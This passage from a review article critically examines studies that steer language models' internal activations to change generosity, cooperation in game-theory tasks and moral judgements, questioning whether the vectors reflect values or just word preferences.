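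They used patching to test whether the features affect giving. This means running the model on one prompt while replacing the values of chosen features with those recorded on another. Under the generous prompt, patching in the selfish values of the System 2 features lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. Patching the System 1 features lowered it by 1.0 point, and patching an equally large random set of the unclassified candidates lowered it by 0.6. Patching generous values in under the selfish prompt produced a similar pattern in the other direction. Among the features that distinguish the two prompts, some therefore affect giving much more than others.

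It is less clear that these features represent concern for the recipient. Zhang and colleagues listed the output tokens that each feature makes more likely. The top three are "split", "50" and "Split" for one System 2 feature, and "zero", "0" and "Zero" for another. In a game where the answer is a number, such features can change the gift just by making particular numbers more likely. This might also explain why the System 2 features had the larger effect, since the reasoning problems include arithmetic and counting. Patching features that the researchers classified by words about fairness or self-interest, a category that includes "50" and "0", changed giving substantially, while patching features classified by emotional words had little effect.

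### Carrying the vector into other games

Patching requires a second prompt to supply the values. For steering, Zhang and colleagues multiplied each System 1 and System 2 feature's direction by the difference in its activity between the generous and selfish prompts, and added up the results in each layer:

f = Σ (generous activity − selfish activity) × feature direction

They added αf to the residual stream in every layer that contained such features, except the first and last. With the neutral prompt, positive strengths moved gifts towards an equal split and negative strengths moved them towards zero.

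They then applied the same vector to the ultimatum, public goods and trust games, and to dictator games in which the recipient got more or less than the dictator gave up. The largest change they report in numbers was in the trust game. As the first player, the model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% at α = 1 and 2.8% at α = −1. Positive steering also raised contributions to the public pot and offers in the ultimatum game, and negative steering lowered them.

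This is a stronger result than a shift in one game, because in the ultimatum and trust games, unlike the dictator game, a player's earnings depend on another player's response. But the result for the second player in the ultimatum game does not fit the name "altruism". Zhang and colleagues asked for the smallest offer the model would accept, and positive steering raised it. Refusing an offer leaves both players with nothing, so a player who cared only about the two players' earnings, whether selfish or altruistic, would accept any offer. Demanding more makes sense for a player who objects to unequal splits. The vector may affect concern for fairness, or it may just make the model name larger sums.

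The dictator games with multipliers could help separate these explanations. In one version the recipient gets a quarter of what the dictator gives up, and in another four times as much. The table shows how much of $100 three hypothetical players would give up:

| Player | Recipient gets a quarter | Recipient gets four times |
|---|---|---|
| Values the recipient's dollar at 50 cents | $0 | $100 |
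| Wants both to end with the same amount | $80 | $20 |
| Habitually answers 50 | $50 | $50 |

Zhang and colleagues report that, in both versions, the model gave more under positive steering and less under negative steering. This shows the direction of the effect, but the test in the table is whether a steered model gives up more money or less as the multiplier rises.

### What the placebo test rules out

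A vector that raised every number the model printed would have increased gifts, offers and investments without making the model more generous. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues ran a placebo test, which applies the same intervention to a task it should not affect. Steering barely changed the model's answers to three short puzzles that have numerical answers but involve no sharing. One asked how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more than the ball. The others asked how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and when a patch of lily pads that doubles daily covers half a lake.

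This is good evidence against a general increase in numbers, but it does not rule out a narrower tendency to name larger amounts when dividing money. A model's answer may also be harder to change when a puzzle has one right solution, because the same shift in scores has less effect on a probability close to 1. A shift that lowers 50% to 27% lowers 99.3% only to 98.2%. The vector could therefore shift the scores equally in both kinds of task but visibly change only the answers to open questions, such as how much to give.

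A better placebo would ask the model to divide money when nobody else benefits. Zhang and colleagues included two such tasks because studies of people suggest that generosity may be related to attitudes to risk and time. In one, the model divided $100 between a safe asset and a risky one with an equal chance of doubling the money or losing it all. In the other, it chose how much to take today and how much to invest for a year at 10%. The wording closely matches that of the dictator game, with x as the amount invested and $100 − x as the amount the model keeps or receives now.

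The paper plots the answers to these two tasks, but its text does not give the size or direction of any change, so the tasks add little evidence of a general concern for others. If positive steering left both kinds of investment unchanged, that would be much better evidence than the puzzles that the vector is specific to sharing. If it raised them, the vector might affect how the model divides any sum, or make it more willing to take risks. Greater willingness to take risks could by itself explain the larger investments in the trust game.

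Steering can change some models' attitude to risk. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that a vector for fear made Qwen3-4B gamble less, although its choices still depended on the expected payoff. Cook and colleagues used vectors for risk tolerance and patience in a simulated job search, where the model had to accept a wage or wait for a better offer. A risk vector changed Phi 4's choices considerably but had no effect on Gemma 3's. If a vector doesn't change a model's choices in a placebo task, that result is therefore more informative when another vector of similar size can change them.

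### Gender and framing in the dictator game

In *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, Ma (2026) tried to steer the influence of a single detail of the prompt, such as the dictator's gender, again using Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts varied the dictator's gender and age, whether the players would meet afterwards, and whether the dictator could only give money or could also take it. An earlier version appeared in 2025 as *Steering Prosocial AI Agents*.

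The model correctly worked out the final amounts in 571 of 1,000 unsteered trials, and Ma analysed only those. It gave nothing in 200 of them and half in the other 371. The odds of a gift were 2.9 times as high when the dictator could only give, and 2.3 times as high when the players would meet. They were 1.2 times as high for female characters as for male ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

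Ma computed a vector for each variable by averaging the residual stream over the trials with each value and subtracting, for example male from female. The vectors for gender and age may overlap, so Ma removed the part of one that pointed along the other:

v_gender|age = v_gender − (v_gender · v_age / |v_age|²) v_age

The result is at right angles to the age vector, and the method extends to more variables. Ma also made a decision vector, v_D, by subtracting the state for a gift of nothing from the state for a gift of $10. The last step was to project the adjusted gender vector onto v_D and add only this projection to the model:

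projection = (v_gender|others · v_D / |v_D|²) v_D

Ma chose the projection to avoid unintended effects on other aspects of the answer, but it also removes everything specific to gender. The expression in brackets is a number, so the projection is always a multiple of v_D, and starting with age or framing would give another multiple of the same vector. After this step, the injected vectors all lie along one line, although Ma describes them as being at right angles to one another. The experiment therefore pushed the model towards or away from a $10 gift, whatever the character's gender.

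The results are consistent with steering not changing how gender affected giving. Ma tested 61 steering strengths at each of 31 layers, with 1,000 trials for each of the 1,891 combinations. The effect of a female character on giving was statistically significant in 320 combinations. It was positive in 315 of these, including some with negative steering strengths, and had almost no correlation with strength. Ma counts these as successful manipulations but acknowledges that they show no clear pattern.

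Chance could have produced a similar count. Without steering, Ma estimated the coefficient for female characters at 0.211, with a standard error of about 0.19. If that were the true value and steering did not change it, about 20% of the combinations would show a significant positive effect and 0.1% a significant negative one. Ma found 16.7% and 0.3%. The decision vector may still have changed how much the model gave overall. Comparing average gifts at different steering strengths would show whether it did.

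Ma also found that the framing vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the decision vector, and concluded that framing has a dominant influence on the decision. But the model gave more often when the prompt only allowed giving, so that wording would have been more common in trials with $10 gifts. The decision vector may therefore partly represent the wording of the prompt.

### Why the size of the push matters

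Steering can also mislead when the push is much larger than the differences that arise without it. In *Social Priors*, for example, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents about people who use AI. Some copies read that users mostly want to help others, and some that users mostly want to exploit others. In a trust game with $10 to invest, the first group sent $5.74 on average and the second $4.08.

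The two groups also differed in their internal activations. Kumar and colleagues used texts labelled by emotion to build a direction for negative feeling, combining anger, disgust, fear and sadness and subtracting joy. On the trust-game prompts, the groups were about 3.6 standard deviations apart along this direction. Negative feeling may have made the second group less trusting.

To test this, the researchers added the emotion direction at three middle layers and measured how far the model's state moved, using the original gap between the groups as the unit. If the emotion direction explained the difference in trust, moving the state by about one gap should have changed transfers by about $1.66. Shifts of up to four gaps either way changed them by at most $0.13. At about 80 gaps, the effect was so large that the group trained on exploitative users sent more than the other group.

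The experiment with the strongest push shows that the direction can affect transfers, but not that negative feeling controls trust in these models or explains why one group normally sends less. Testing that explanation requires a push comparable to the differences that occur without steering. A push of four gaps is already larger than the difference that training produced, so the natural effect of this direction at these layers is probably even smaller than $0.13. Other emotion directions or layers may matter more. Kumar and colleagues changed transfers by up to $3.84 by adding the same kind of combination at later layers, but they did not match the strengths to the natural gap.

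Zhang and colleagues' α = 1 seems a natural amount because it adds exactly the recorded difference between a selfish and a generous prompt. However, they added it in many layers, and the shift at each layer carries over to the next. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, adding one gap at each of three layers moved the measured state by about 1.9 gaps. The total shift in Zhang and colleagues' experiment may therefore have been much larger than the original difference. Zhang and colleagues could check this by measuring the steered states along f and comparing them with the states that ordinary prompts produce. Very strong steering can also disrupt the model. Sun and Zhang found mismatches between the model's stated reasoning and its final choices when they used their altruism vector at high strengths.

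### Stronger tests of transfer

Zhang and colleagues' games have different rules, but their prompts all ask for an integer x, and a fairer or more generous player usually chooses a larger one. The simplest way to check whether a vector makes the model more selfish or merely makes "0" more likely would be to ask how much the model keeps. A vector that increases selfishness should then produce answers near 100, while one that merely makes "0" more likely would lead the model to give all the money away. In all eight prompt variations used to select the features, x is the other player's share, so none of them allows this check.

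Changing the story would test whether the vector depends on the vocabulary of giving. Cook and colleagues came closer to such a test by building a vector from a dictator game disguised as currency trading, in which a trader chooses what discount to offer a buyer and earns most by offering none. One set of prompts called the model "a rationally optimizing agent", and the other "a fair and equitable agent". They took the difference in the model's internal states between the two sets and applied it in the ordinary dictator game. In the four models they show, steering towards self-interest tended to move offers towards zero, and steering towards fairness towards half. Gemma 3, which gave nothing without steering, moved towards an equal split only at extreme steering strengths.

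This is better evidence of transfer across descriptions, because the trading story does not mention sharing a pot of money. But one set of prompts contained the words "fair and equitable", and the answer in both games was a proportion p, where a larger p meant a better deal for the other side. A game without a sum to divide, such as the stag hunt, would also remove this similarity in the answers.

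For the trust game, Kumar and colleagues used a control that would also be useful in steering experiments. A random device with the same record of returns as the second player decided how much to send back, and the second player still received the rest. After ten exchanges with low returns, the models trained on exploitative users sent $0.08 when a person controlled the return and $7.19 when the device did. A vector for trust in people should raise investment only when a person controls the return. A vector for generosity should raise it in both cases, since the other player benefits either way, but so would a vector for risk-taking. The risky investment that Zhang and colleagues offered their model could separate these two, because it benefits nobody else and so only a vector for risk-taking should make the model invest more in it.

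## What a cooperation vector changes inside the model

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos examined the internal states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for evidence that comparing answers cannot provide. They measured how its leaning towards cooperation or defection changes from layer to layer as it processes a prisoner's dilemma, then altered its internal state along one direction. They conclude that this direction controls the choice. They also conclude, on stronger evidence, that the cooperation of larger models depends on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect".

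### Reading a prediction before the last layer

To get word scores after the last layer, a language model rescales its residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion after an earlier layer ℓ:

scores after layer ℓ = W_U · norm(h_ℓ)

The scores at each layer estimate what the model would predict if it stopped there. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos calculated P(Cooperate) at each layer from the scores for "Cooperate" and "Defect", ignoring all other tokens. After the last layer, this equals the model's actual probability of choosing "Cooperate" when only those two words are counted.

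The researchers averaged the readings over 50 prompts, taking each reading at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Each prompt contained the payoffs, an invented history of 5 to 24 rounds in which both players had kept defecting, and a statement that mutual defection is the Nash equilibrium. It instructed the model to maximise its own total payoff and to reason step by step before giving a one-word answer.

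Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, numbered from 0. Up to layer 23, "Defect" had the higher probability under the lens. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose rapidly to 0.952 at layer 30, but fell to 0.393 at the last layer. The gap between the two scores ("Cooperate" minus "Defect") went from about +3.0 to −0.4 in that last step. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the late rise a "cooperative override" and the final drop a correction. They also found a late rise in two larger models, but "Cooperate" was still the more probable answer at the last layer of both, at 0.589 in Qwen2.5-72B and 0.821 in Llama-3-70B.

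The lens shows what information is present at a layer, not what the model uses or will say, and later layers may overwrite the leading word (*PatchLens*, 2026). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, adds that the lens assumes the middle layers store information in the format the output step expects. The lens therefore cannot show that the model plans to defect, feels an urge to cooperate and finally restrains itself.

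That assumption fails in some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that in GPT-Neo-2.7B the lens systematically favoured some words over others until the very end of the network. A similar bias towards "Cooperate" in Llama-3-8B could account for part of the late rise and would disappear at the last layer, as the rise does. A constant bias couldn't explain all of the rise, because Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that it changes with the history of the game. The early preference for "Defect" may arise simply because the invented histories repeat that word many times.

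The researchers also tried to find which parts of the model produce the rise by setting the output of selected attention heads to zero. These heads carry information from one position in the text to another. Zeroing all 32 heads in layer 10 changed P(Cooperate) by 0.220, which confirmed that the procedure worked. Zeroing the five heads that attended most to the opponent's past moves changed it by at most 0.072 individually and 0.041 together. An earlier version of the paper reported no effect, because a programming error had left every head running. The corrected result suggests that the rise does not depend on these five heads, although others may matter.

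Llama-3-8B already leaned towards "Cooperate" before it was trained as an assistant. In this base version, P(Cooperate) passed 0.60 by layer 13, peaked near 0.99 at layers 27 and 28, and stayed high through the output. These readings come from an earlier and less controlled set of prompts, but the contrast with the assistant version is large. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest that the model absorbed the leaning from human writing, which is mostly cooperative in tone, and that later training restrained it. If the leaning reflects a value, the developers probably did not instill it through that later training.

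### Do the readings match how the models play?

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report that the final readings put the models in the same order as their behaviour when they reason step by step. They measure behaviour by its distance from the Nash equilibrium. If two players cooperate in shares a and b of the rounds, the distance in the prisoner's dilemma is

d = √(2a² + 2b²)

Constant mutual defection gives 0 and constant mutual cooperation gives 2. The table compares the final readings with the average distances when two copies of each model played 50 rounds:

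| Model | Final P(Cooperate) | Distance, answering directly | Distance, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.393 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.589 | 2.00 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.821 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The claimed match is a mistake. The paper describes Llama-3-70B's distance of 0.00 as full cooperation, but by its own definition that distance means almost constant defection. So Llama-3-70B, which had the most cooperative reading, cooperated least when it reasoned first.

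The readings fit direct answers better, since the 8B model has the lowest reading and is the only one of the three that defects. This makes sense, because the researchers took the readings before any reasoning. But the two larger models cooperated in every round, so their behaviour can't confirm that a reading of 0.821 means more cooperation than 0.589. The readings also don't match cooperation rates. Llama-3-8B had a reading of 0.393 but cooperated in only about 2% of rounds when it answered directly. The lens prompts left out the chat formatting used in the games, which may explain some of the difference.

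Llama-3-70B cooperated in every round when it answered immediately, but in almost none (0.00) when it reasoned first. A lens reading taken before the reasoning starts would not predict this drop, so it is a poor guide to how a model will act after reasoning.

### Steering and clamping

To test whether the internal state affects the choice, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used a vector of length one, v, which they had computed earlier as an average difference between activations at layer 22. They applied it in two ways. In ordinary steering, they added αv at layers 20, 22 and 24, at every position in the text. In clamping, they changed only layer 22 at the last position, using the formula

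h′ = h − (h · v)v + cv

The formula replaces h · v, the component of the state along v, with the chosen value c. Suppose this component is 4 on one prompt and −2 on another. Adding 5v would change these values to 9 and 3, while clamping at c = 5 would set both to 5. Clamping therefore removes any variation between prompts along this direction and leaves the rest of the state at that layer and position unchanged.

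| Intervention | P(Cooperate) | Text the model went on to write |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, α = −5 | 0.005 | Fluent |
| None | 0.393 | Fluent |
| Steering, α = +5 | 0.509 | No sample given |
| Steering, α = +10 | 0.821 | Broken, with fragments such as "BUT BE HUB CO" |
| Steering, α = +40 | 0.953 | Repeated non-Latin characters |
| Clamping, c = −30 | 0.000 | Fluent |
| Clamping, c = +30 | 0.925 | Fluent |

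Steering at α = +5 raised P(Cooperate) by 12 percentage points, though the effect would have looked larger or smaller if the experiment had recorded only the more likely word. Stronger steering towards cooperation soon damaged the text. Clamping worked much better. Each increase in c raised P(Cooperate), and the samples remained readable at both ends of the range. These samples are only eight tokens long, so they show that clamping does not immediately break the model's writing, but they do not show whether the model can still reason or play a full game.

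The samples also show a weakness in the measure. Without steering, the model continued the prompt with "Please respond with your answer. I", which contains neither "Cooperate" nor "Defect". No sample at the other settings contains either word. P(Cooperate) therefore compares two words at a point where the model was about to write something else, so it can rise from 0.000 to 0.925 even if both words remain unlikely. Chojnacki's choice of steering strengths avoided this problem.

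Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did not use steered play for their quantitative results. Their interventions show that the internal state affects how the model ranks the two words, but not that a clamped model would cooperate for 50 rounds. To show that, they would have to let the model finish its reasoning and record the move it chose.

In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiment, steering also had a larger effect in the negative direction. Steering at −5 lowered P(Cooperate) by 39 percentage points and moved the gap between the scores by about 4.9, roughly ten times the shift of about 0.5 at +5. This contradicts their explanation of why Sun and Zhang's altruism vector worked better in the positive direction. They attribute that result to the override, on the grounds that a positive push amplifies a process that is already active, while a negative push can only suppress it.

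### How special is the direction?

If v represents cooperation, the same method should find a similar vector when applied to new prompts. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested this by extracting a vector at layer 22 from each of three new sets of prompts. They compared the vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The new vectors were nearly identical to one another, with similarities of 0.979 to 0.995, but almost at right angles to v, with similarities between −0.011 and −0.016.

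Llama-3-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and two random vectors in a space of that size typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative. The fresh vectors were therefore no closer to the original than random vectors would be.

The researchers also tested three random directions. All the figures below are values of P(Cooperate), which was 0.393 without any intervention:

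| Direction | α = −5 | α = +10 | α = +40 | c = −30 | c = +30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.005 | 0.821 | 0.953 | 0.000 | 0.925 |
| Fresh A | 0.041 | 0.120 | 0.996 | 0.048 | 0.081 |
| Fresh B | 0.018 | 0.464 | 0.998 | 0.020 | 0.506 |
| Fresh C | 0.025 | 0.179 | 0.997 | 0.034 | 0.206 |
| Random 1 | 0.739 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.786 | 0.111 |
| Random 2 | 0.128 | 0.684 | 0.157 | 0.039 | 0.064 |
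| Random 3 | 0.566 | 0.188 | 0.100 | 0.858 | 0.038 |

The fresh vectors raised cooperation strongly at α = +40, a strength at which the original vector had already produced gibberish. At α = +10, two of the three lowered cooperation, and clamping them at +30 also left two of the three below the unsteered level. The vectors may mainly represent the opponent's earlier moves, since the prompt sets contrasted histories in which the opponent had defected with histories in which it had cooperated. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds of history apart at every layer without error, but information that is easy to read from a model's state may have little influence on its choice.

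Lekeas and Stamatopoulos acknowledge that extraction is sensitive to the prompts, and base their case for the original vector on the clamping results. They describe the random directions as erratic and inconsistent in sign. That is fair for Random 2, but the sign of a random direction is arbitrary, and the other two behave quite regularly if we reverse them. Clamping from −30 to +30 then raises P(Cooperate) from 0.038 to 0.858 for Random 3 and from 0.111 to 0.786 for Random 1. At a steering strength of +5, the reversed vectors give 0.566 and 0.739, both higher than the original vector's 0.509.

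The original vector still had the widest range when clamped, but two of only three random directions came close, perhaps because the intervention was so large. If the residual stream at layer 22 has a length of about 35, as in the Llama model from *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, clamping at 30 creates a component almost as long as the whole state. A change that large can disturb the ranking of two unlikely words for many reasons. Repeating the test with a hundred random directions, at smaller values of c, would show whether the original vector is unusual.

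### The stag hunt reversal

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also used the original vector in a stag hunt. Hunting stag together earns each player 4, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and hunting hare always earns 3. Without steering, two copies of Llama-3-8B settled on stag when they answered directly. The vector that favoured "Cooperate" in the prisoner's dilemma pushed the model towards "Hare", the less cooperative choice.

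A change in values would not normally do this. Suppose a player expects the partner to hunt stag with probability q and again gives the partner's points a weight of w. The stag is then worth 4q(1 + w) + 3w(1 − q), and the hare is worth 3 + 3w(1 − q). The stag is the better choice when

q > 3 / (4(1 + w))

A selfish player (w = 0) needs to be more than 75% confident that the partner will choose the stag before choosing it too, while a player with w = 0.5 needs to be only 50% confident. Greater concern for the partner and greater optimism about what the partner will do therefore both favour the stag. The vector made the model choose the stag less often, so neither a general increase in concern nor a general increase in trust can explain both results.

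The result is easier to explain if the vector acts on words or on patterns in the prompt. It may happen to raise the score of "Hare" relative to "Stag", as it raises "Cooperate" relative to "Defect". Or it may push the model away from the move that fills the history. Both players had kept defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, so breaking the pattern meant cooperating. In the stag hunt, it would mean hunting hare if the prompts showed both players repeatedly hunting stag. Prisoner's dilemma prompts with a history of mutual cooperation would test this second explanation, because a vector that breaks patterns should then favour "Defect".

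The vector did not carry over well to the other games either. In the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to attend the same event but disagree about which, the vector had an effect only at the ends of the range. It did not transfer to matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Neither game has a move that is clearly more cooperative, so these results are weaker evidence about values than those from the stag hunt.

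### Neutral labels and random games

The best evidence that words matter comes from unsteered play. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the neutral labels "Circle" and "Square", the three larger models' cooperation rates fell to between 36% and 52%. On six randomly generated social dilemmas with the same labels, their rates fell to between 0% and 39%. The usual late rise in the lens readings also disappeared with the neutral labels.

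Leaving out the statement about the equilibrium made no such difference, and neither did rescaling the payoffs. Rescaling is a limited test, however, because a player who gives fixed weight to the other's points has the same reasons to cooperate when every payoff doubles. Increasing only the reward for defecting against a cooperator would be a better test.

The paper concludes that a circuit triggered by words, "rather than missing competence", keeps the models from equilibrium play. The results of the neutral games do not justify ruling out missing competence, because removing the familiar words did not reveal skilled strategic play. A cooperation rate near one half is neither what a selfish player would choose in a single round nor a stable pattern of mutual cooperation. Across all 48 random games, many of which were not dilemmas, Llama-3-8B came close to an equilibrium in 8% and Qwen2.5-32B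 in 17%.

The smallest model, Llama-3-8B, responded in the opposite way, cooperating in only 2% of rounds with the original labels but in 72% with "Circle" and "Square". This is awkward for the paper's account, because the researchers studied the override most closely in this model. The original labels made it cooperate less overall, whatever they did to its middle layers.

The model also came close to constant cooperation in one of the random dilemmas. The average distance from equilibrium was 1.92 out of 2, so both copies cooperated in at least about nine rounds out of ten. Each player would have scored more by defecting, whatever the other did, but both scored one point more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. The model may have responded to that benefit, but the cooperative move was called "Circle", so a bias towards that word could have produced the same result.

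### A link to a word, or a disposition the word calls up

The relabelling results for the larger models fit two accounts. In the first, the models have learned from human text that "Cooperate" is a likely answer when it appears beside "Defect". The payoffs would then have little effect on the choice, and a vector that strengthens this link would resemble the colour-word features in Chojnacki's experiment. In the second, the models are somewhat disposed to seek outcomes that are good for both players, but only act on this when they recognise the kind of situation from the word. People may also behave differently when a familiar word makes them notice that a choice affects someone else.

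When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired any of the larger models with Llama-3-8B, which defects, the larger model's cooperation collapsed, while pairs of large models could sustain cooperation. A disposition to cooperate with those who cooperate would produce this pattern, but the wording of the history could also explain it. Each defection by the opponent adds the word "Defect" to the history, which could make the model more likely to write it.

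The switch to defection under step-by-step reasoning doesn't decide between the two explanations either. Reasoning may have made Llama-3-70B respond to the payoffs instead of following a familiar association. It may also have made the model give more weight to the instruction to maximise its own payoff, which would override even a real concern for the other player. Running the same comparison without that instruction would show whether reasoning itself reduces cooperation.

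Several changes to the prompt would give different results under the two accounts:

| Change to the prompt | If the model has learned a link to the word | If the word calls up a cooperative disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Give the name "Cooperate" to the selfish move | It chooses the selfish move | It tends to choose the move that helps both players |
| Call the moves "Circle" and "Square", but mention cooperation in the introduction | Its choice changes little | It chooses the cooperative move more often |
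| Raise only the reward for defecting against a cooperator | It keeps choosing "Cooperate" | It stops cooperating once the reward is high enough |

Swapping the names is the clearest of these tests, as it would have been for Chojnacki's colours. The researchers should also ask the model what payoffs each pair of moves gives, to check that it reads the table correctly. Adding the steering vector to the same prompts would show whether the vector strengthens the model's response to the word or its disposition to cooperate.

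The evidence about the vector currently favours the first account, mainly because of the stag hunt. A disposition to seek good outcomes for both players should not lead a model away from the stag, which gives both players their highest payoff. The evidence about the larger models' ordinary cooperation is less conclusive, because that cooperation clearly depends on the labels but the relabelling test cannot show what the labels activate.

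The two sets of findings also come from different models. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos steered and clamped only Llama-3-8B, the one model of their four that defects under the original labels. For the larger models they have lens readings, which are correlational. If the direction found in the small model has a counterpart in Llama-3-70B, clamping it at a low value should end that model's constant cooperation, while clamping it at an ordinary value should not. Until someone runs that experiment, there is no causal evidence for any of the models whose cooperation they set out to explain.

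## Steering moral judgements

Researchers have also steered models that judge cases instead of playing games. The model reads about a lie, a theft or a family conflict and says whether the conduct is acceptable, or which moral theory applies. Unlike in games, the model can't misread payoffs and doesn't have to predict an opponent. But it expresses its judgements in words such as "wrong" and "acceptable", which models also use for bad manners and weak arguments. A vector that makes a model judge lying more harshly could therefore be making it judge everything more harshly.

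### Changing the reasons a model gives

Tlaie (2024), in *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models*, made an early attempt to steer a model between schools of ethics. The model was Gemma-2B, which has 18 layers. One steering text stated that only moral duties matter, whatever the consequences, which is roughly the view of Immanuel Kant. The other stated that only consequences matter, which is the core of utilitarianism. Tlaie's method rescales the model's activations instead of adding a fixed vector to them. It measures how similar the activations on a dilemma are to the activations on each steering text, then multiplies the dilemma's activations by

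1 + (similarity to the target text) − (similarity to the opposing text)

Tlaie tested this on one dilemma, in which a person learns that a parent has committed a crime and must either protect the parent or report the crime. Gemma-2B answered five times for each steered layer, and two LLM judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, sorted the answers into schools of ethics. Steering moved the answers towards the intended school, most effectively at early and late layers, and worked better than Turner and colleagues' activation addition. But in the sample answers that Tlaie prints, only the model's reasons changed, and it recommended reporting the parent under both kinds of steering and without any.

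Tlaie tested steering on only one dilemma, and used the paper's six other dilemmas and its questionnaire about moral attitudes to compare unsteered models.

Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, tested a similar contrast on 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. They used the chat models Llama 2, Vicuna and Yi-1.5, each with six or seven billion parameters. In each model they looked for layers where the same attention heads carry information relevant to both utilitarianism and deontology (duty-based ethics), but different neurons are associated with each theory. They then blocked the signal from those heads to the neurons associated with one theory, which should favour the other.

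To score the result, they looked at the token that follows the phrase "From a" in the model's answer, and compared the probabilities of the first tokens of "utilitarianism" and "deontology". The table gives the average utilitarian share:

| Model | No steering | Deontological neurons blocked | Utilitarian neurons blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 62.5% | 83.5% | 19.6% |
| Vicuna | 80.9% | 61.0% | 15.5% |
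| Yi-1.5 | 58.1% | 89.1% | 15.8% |

Five of the six interventions worked as intended. The exception was blocking Vicuna's deontological neurons, which made the model less utilitarian, although Yuan and colleagues describe this only as a milder response.

For finer control, they used the model's internal states under the two kinds of blocking to compute a utilitarian direction u and a deontological direction d. They then made the smallest change to the residual stream that satisfies

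k(d − u) · h′ = log(weight on duties / weight on consequences)

where k is a constant. Equal weights make the right-hand side zero, while a weight of 0.3 on duties and 0.7 on consequences makes it about −0.85. This is a form of the clamping that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used, because it gives the state the same component along d − u whatever the dilemma.

With steering, the average utilitarian share missed its target by about 2 percentage points in Llama 2 and 5 in Vicuna across eleven requested weights from 0 to 100%. Written instructions that stated the weights did much worse in the middle of the range. For example, Llama 2 scored about 10% when prompted for 40% utilitarianism. But at 0 and 100%, the instructions missed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so steering had no advantage for getting a purely utilitarian or deontological answer.

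The score measures whether the model names "utilitarianism" or "deontology", and Yuan and colleagues used the same two words to choose which neurons to block. They identified the neurons by how closely their weights aligned with the model's output vectors for those words. Blocking them could therefore change the label without changing the reasoning much. The researchers report that human evaluation also supported their method, which makes a change of label alone less likely. But the score does not record whom the model judged to be wrong, and as Tlaie's example shows, the two theories can recommend the same action.

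### Changing the verdict

Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, scored the moral verdict itself. They wrote pairs of unfinished sentences that differ in a few words but call for opposite judgements, such as "Lying to save lives is morally" and "Lying to save face is morally", and expanded these into 284 pairs by simple rewording. They computed a separate vector for each pair by taking the difference between the two sentences' feed-forward block outputs at the last token. (Feed-forward blocks are the part of each layer that contains the model's neurons.) They then added this vector at the last token in ten layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

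Liga and Yu measured moral judgements by the logit margin, which is the logit score of permissive words such as "acceptable" minus that of restrictive words such as "wrong". It plays the same role as the gap d between "Cooperate" and "Defect" in the prisoner's dilemma. To exclude trivial changes, they also steered neutral prompts such as "The capital of France is". On these prompts, 95% of the shifts in the margin were smaller than 0.078, so they counted a moral pair as a success only if its margin moved by more than that in the expected direction.

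At a steering strength of 1.2, which worked best, 57 of the 284 moral pairs (20.1%) passed the threshold of 0.078. This threshold is low, since a shift of that size would raise an even chance between two words to only 52%. It also comes from neutral prompts steered at strengths of at most 1, so it may be too low for a strength of 1.2. At a strength of 1, only 10 moral pairs (3.5%) passed, which is no better than the 5% of neutral shifts that exceed the threshold by definition.

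Steering individual neurons seemed to work far better. Liga and Yu steered five neurons in each of two late layers and report success on every pair. They also report that the effect reversed on every pair when they changed the sign of the steering strength. But they had first tested each neuron to see which sign raised the permissive margin, and they halved the threshold for this experiment. The result shows that a few late neurons can affect the choice of word, but it does not locate a moral judgement in the model.

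Steering left the neutral text unchanged in all 852 comparisons. This rules out general damage, but a question about France's capital does not test whether a vector also changes judgements of manners or food. Liga and Yu did not compare their vectors with random ones, and they chose the best steering strength using the same pairs they report results on.

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) included random vectors and tried to separate the verdict from the framing of the question. Some questions asked whether an action was acceptable given a social rule, and others whether it was acceptable given its effects on those involved. In each group, half the correct answers were "acceptable" and half "unacceptable". Shi trained a simple classifier on the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to distinguish the two kinds of question, and used its weights as a framing vector. A second classifier, trained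 on the correct answers, gave a verdict vector. Both vectors could also be computed in similar models from Meta and Mistral.

The framing vector was almost unrelated to the correct verdict, with a correlation of 0.03, yet adding it changed the model's verdicts considerably. At α = 60, which is about 14% of the residual stream's length, it raised the log-odds of "acceptable" on rule-framed questions by 2.0 for acceptable actions and 2.9 for unacceptable ones. A rise of 2.0 turns a probability of 10% into about 45%. At α = 40, two random vectors had less than half the framing vector's effect, and the verdict vector had about half when the action was acceptable.

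The framing vector made the model more approving in general, since Shi notes that α = +60 raised approval for all four combinations of question and correct answer. The vector looks selective because Shi's results for consequence-framed questions have the opposite sign, at −0.6 and −1.4, but these figures seem to come from α = −60.

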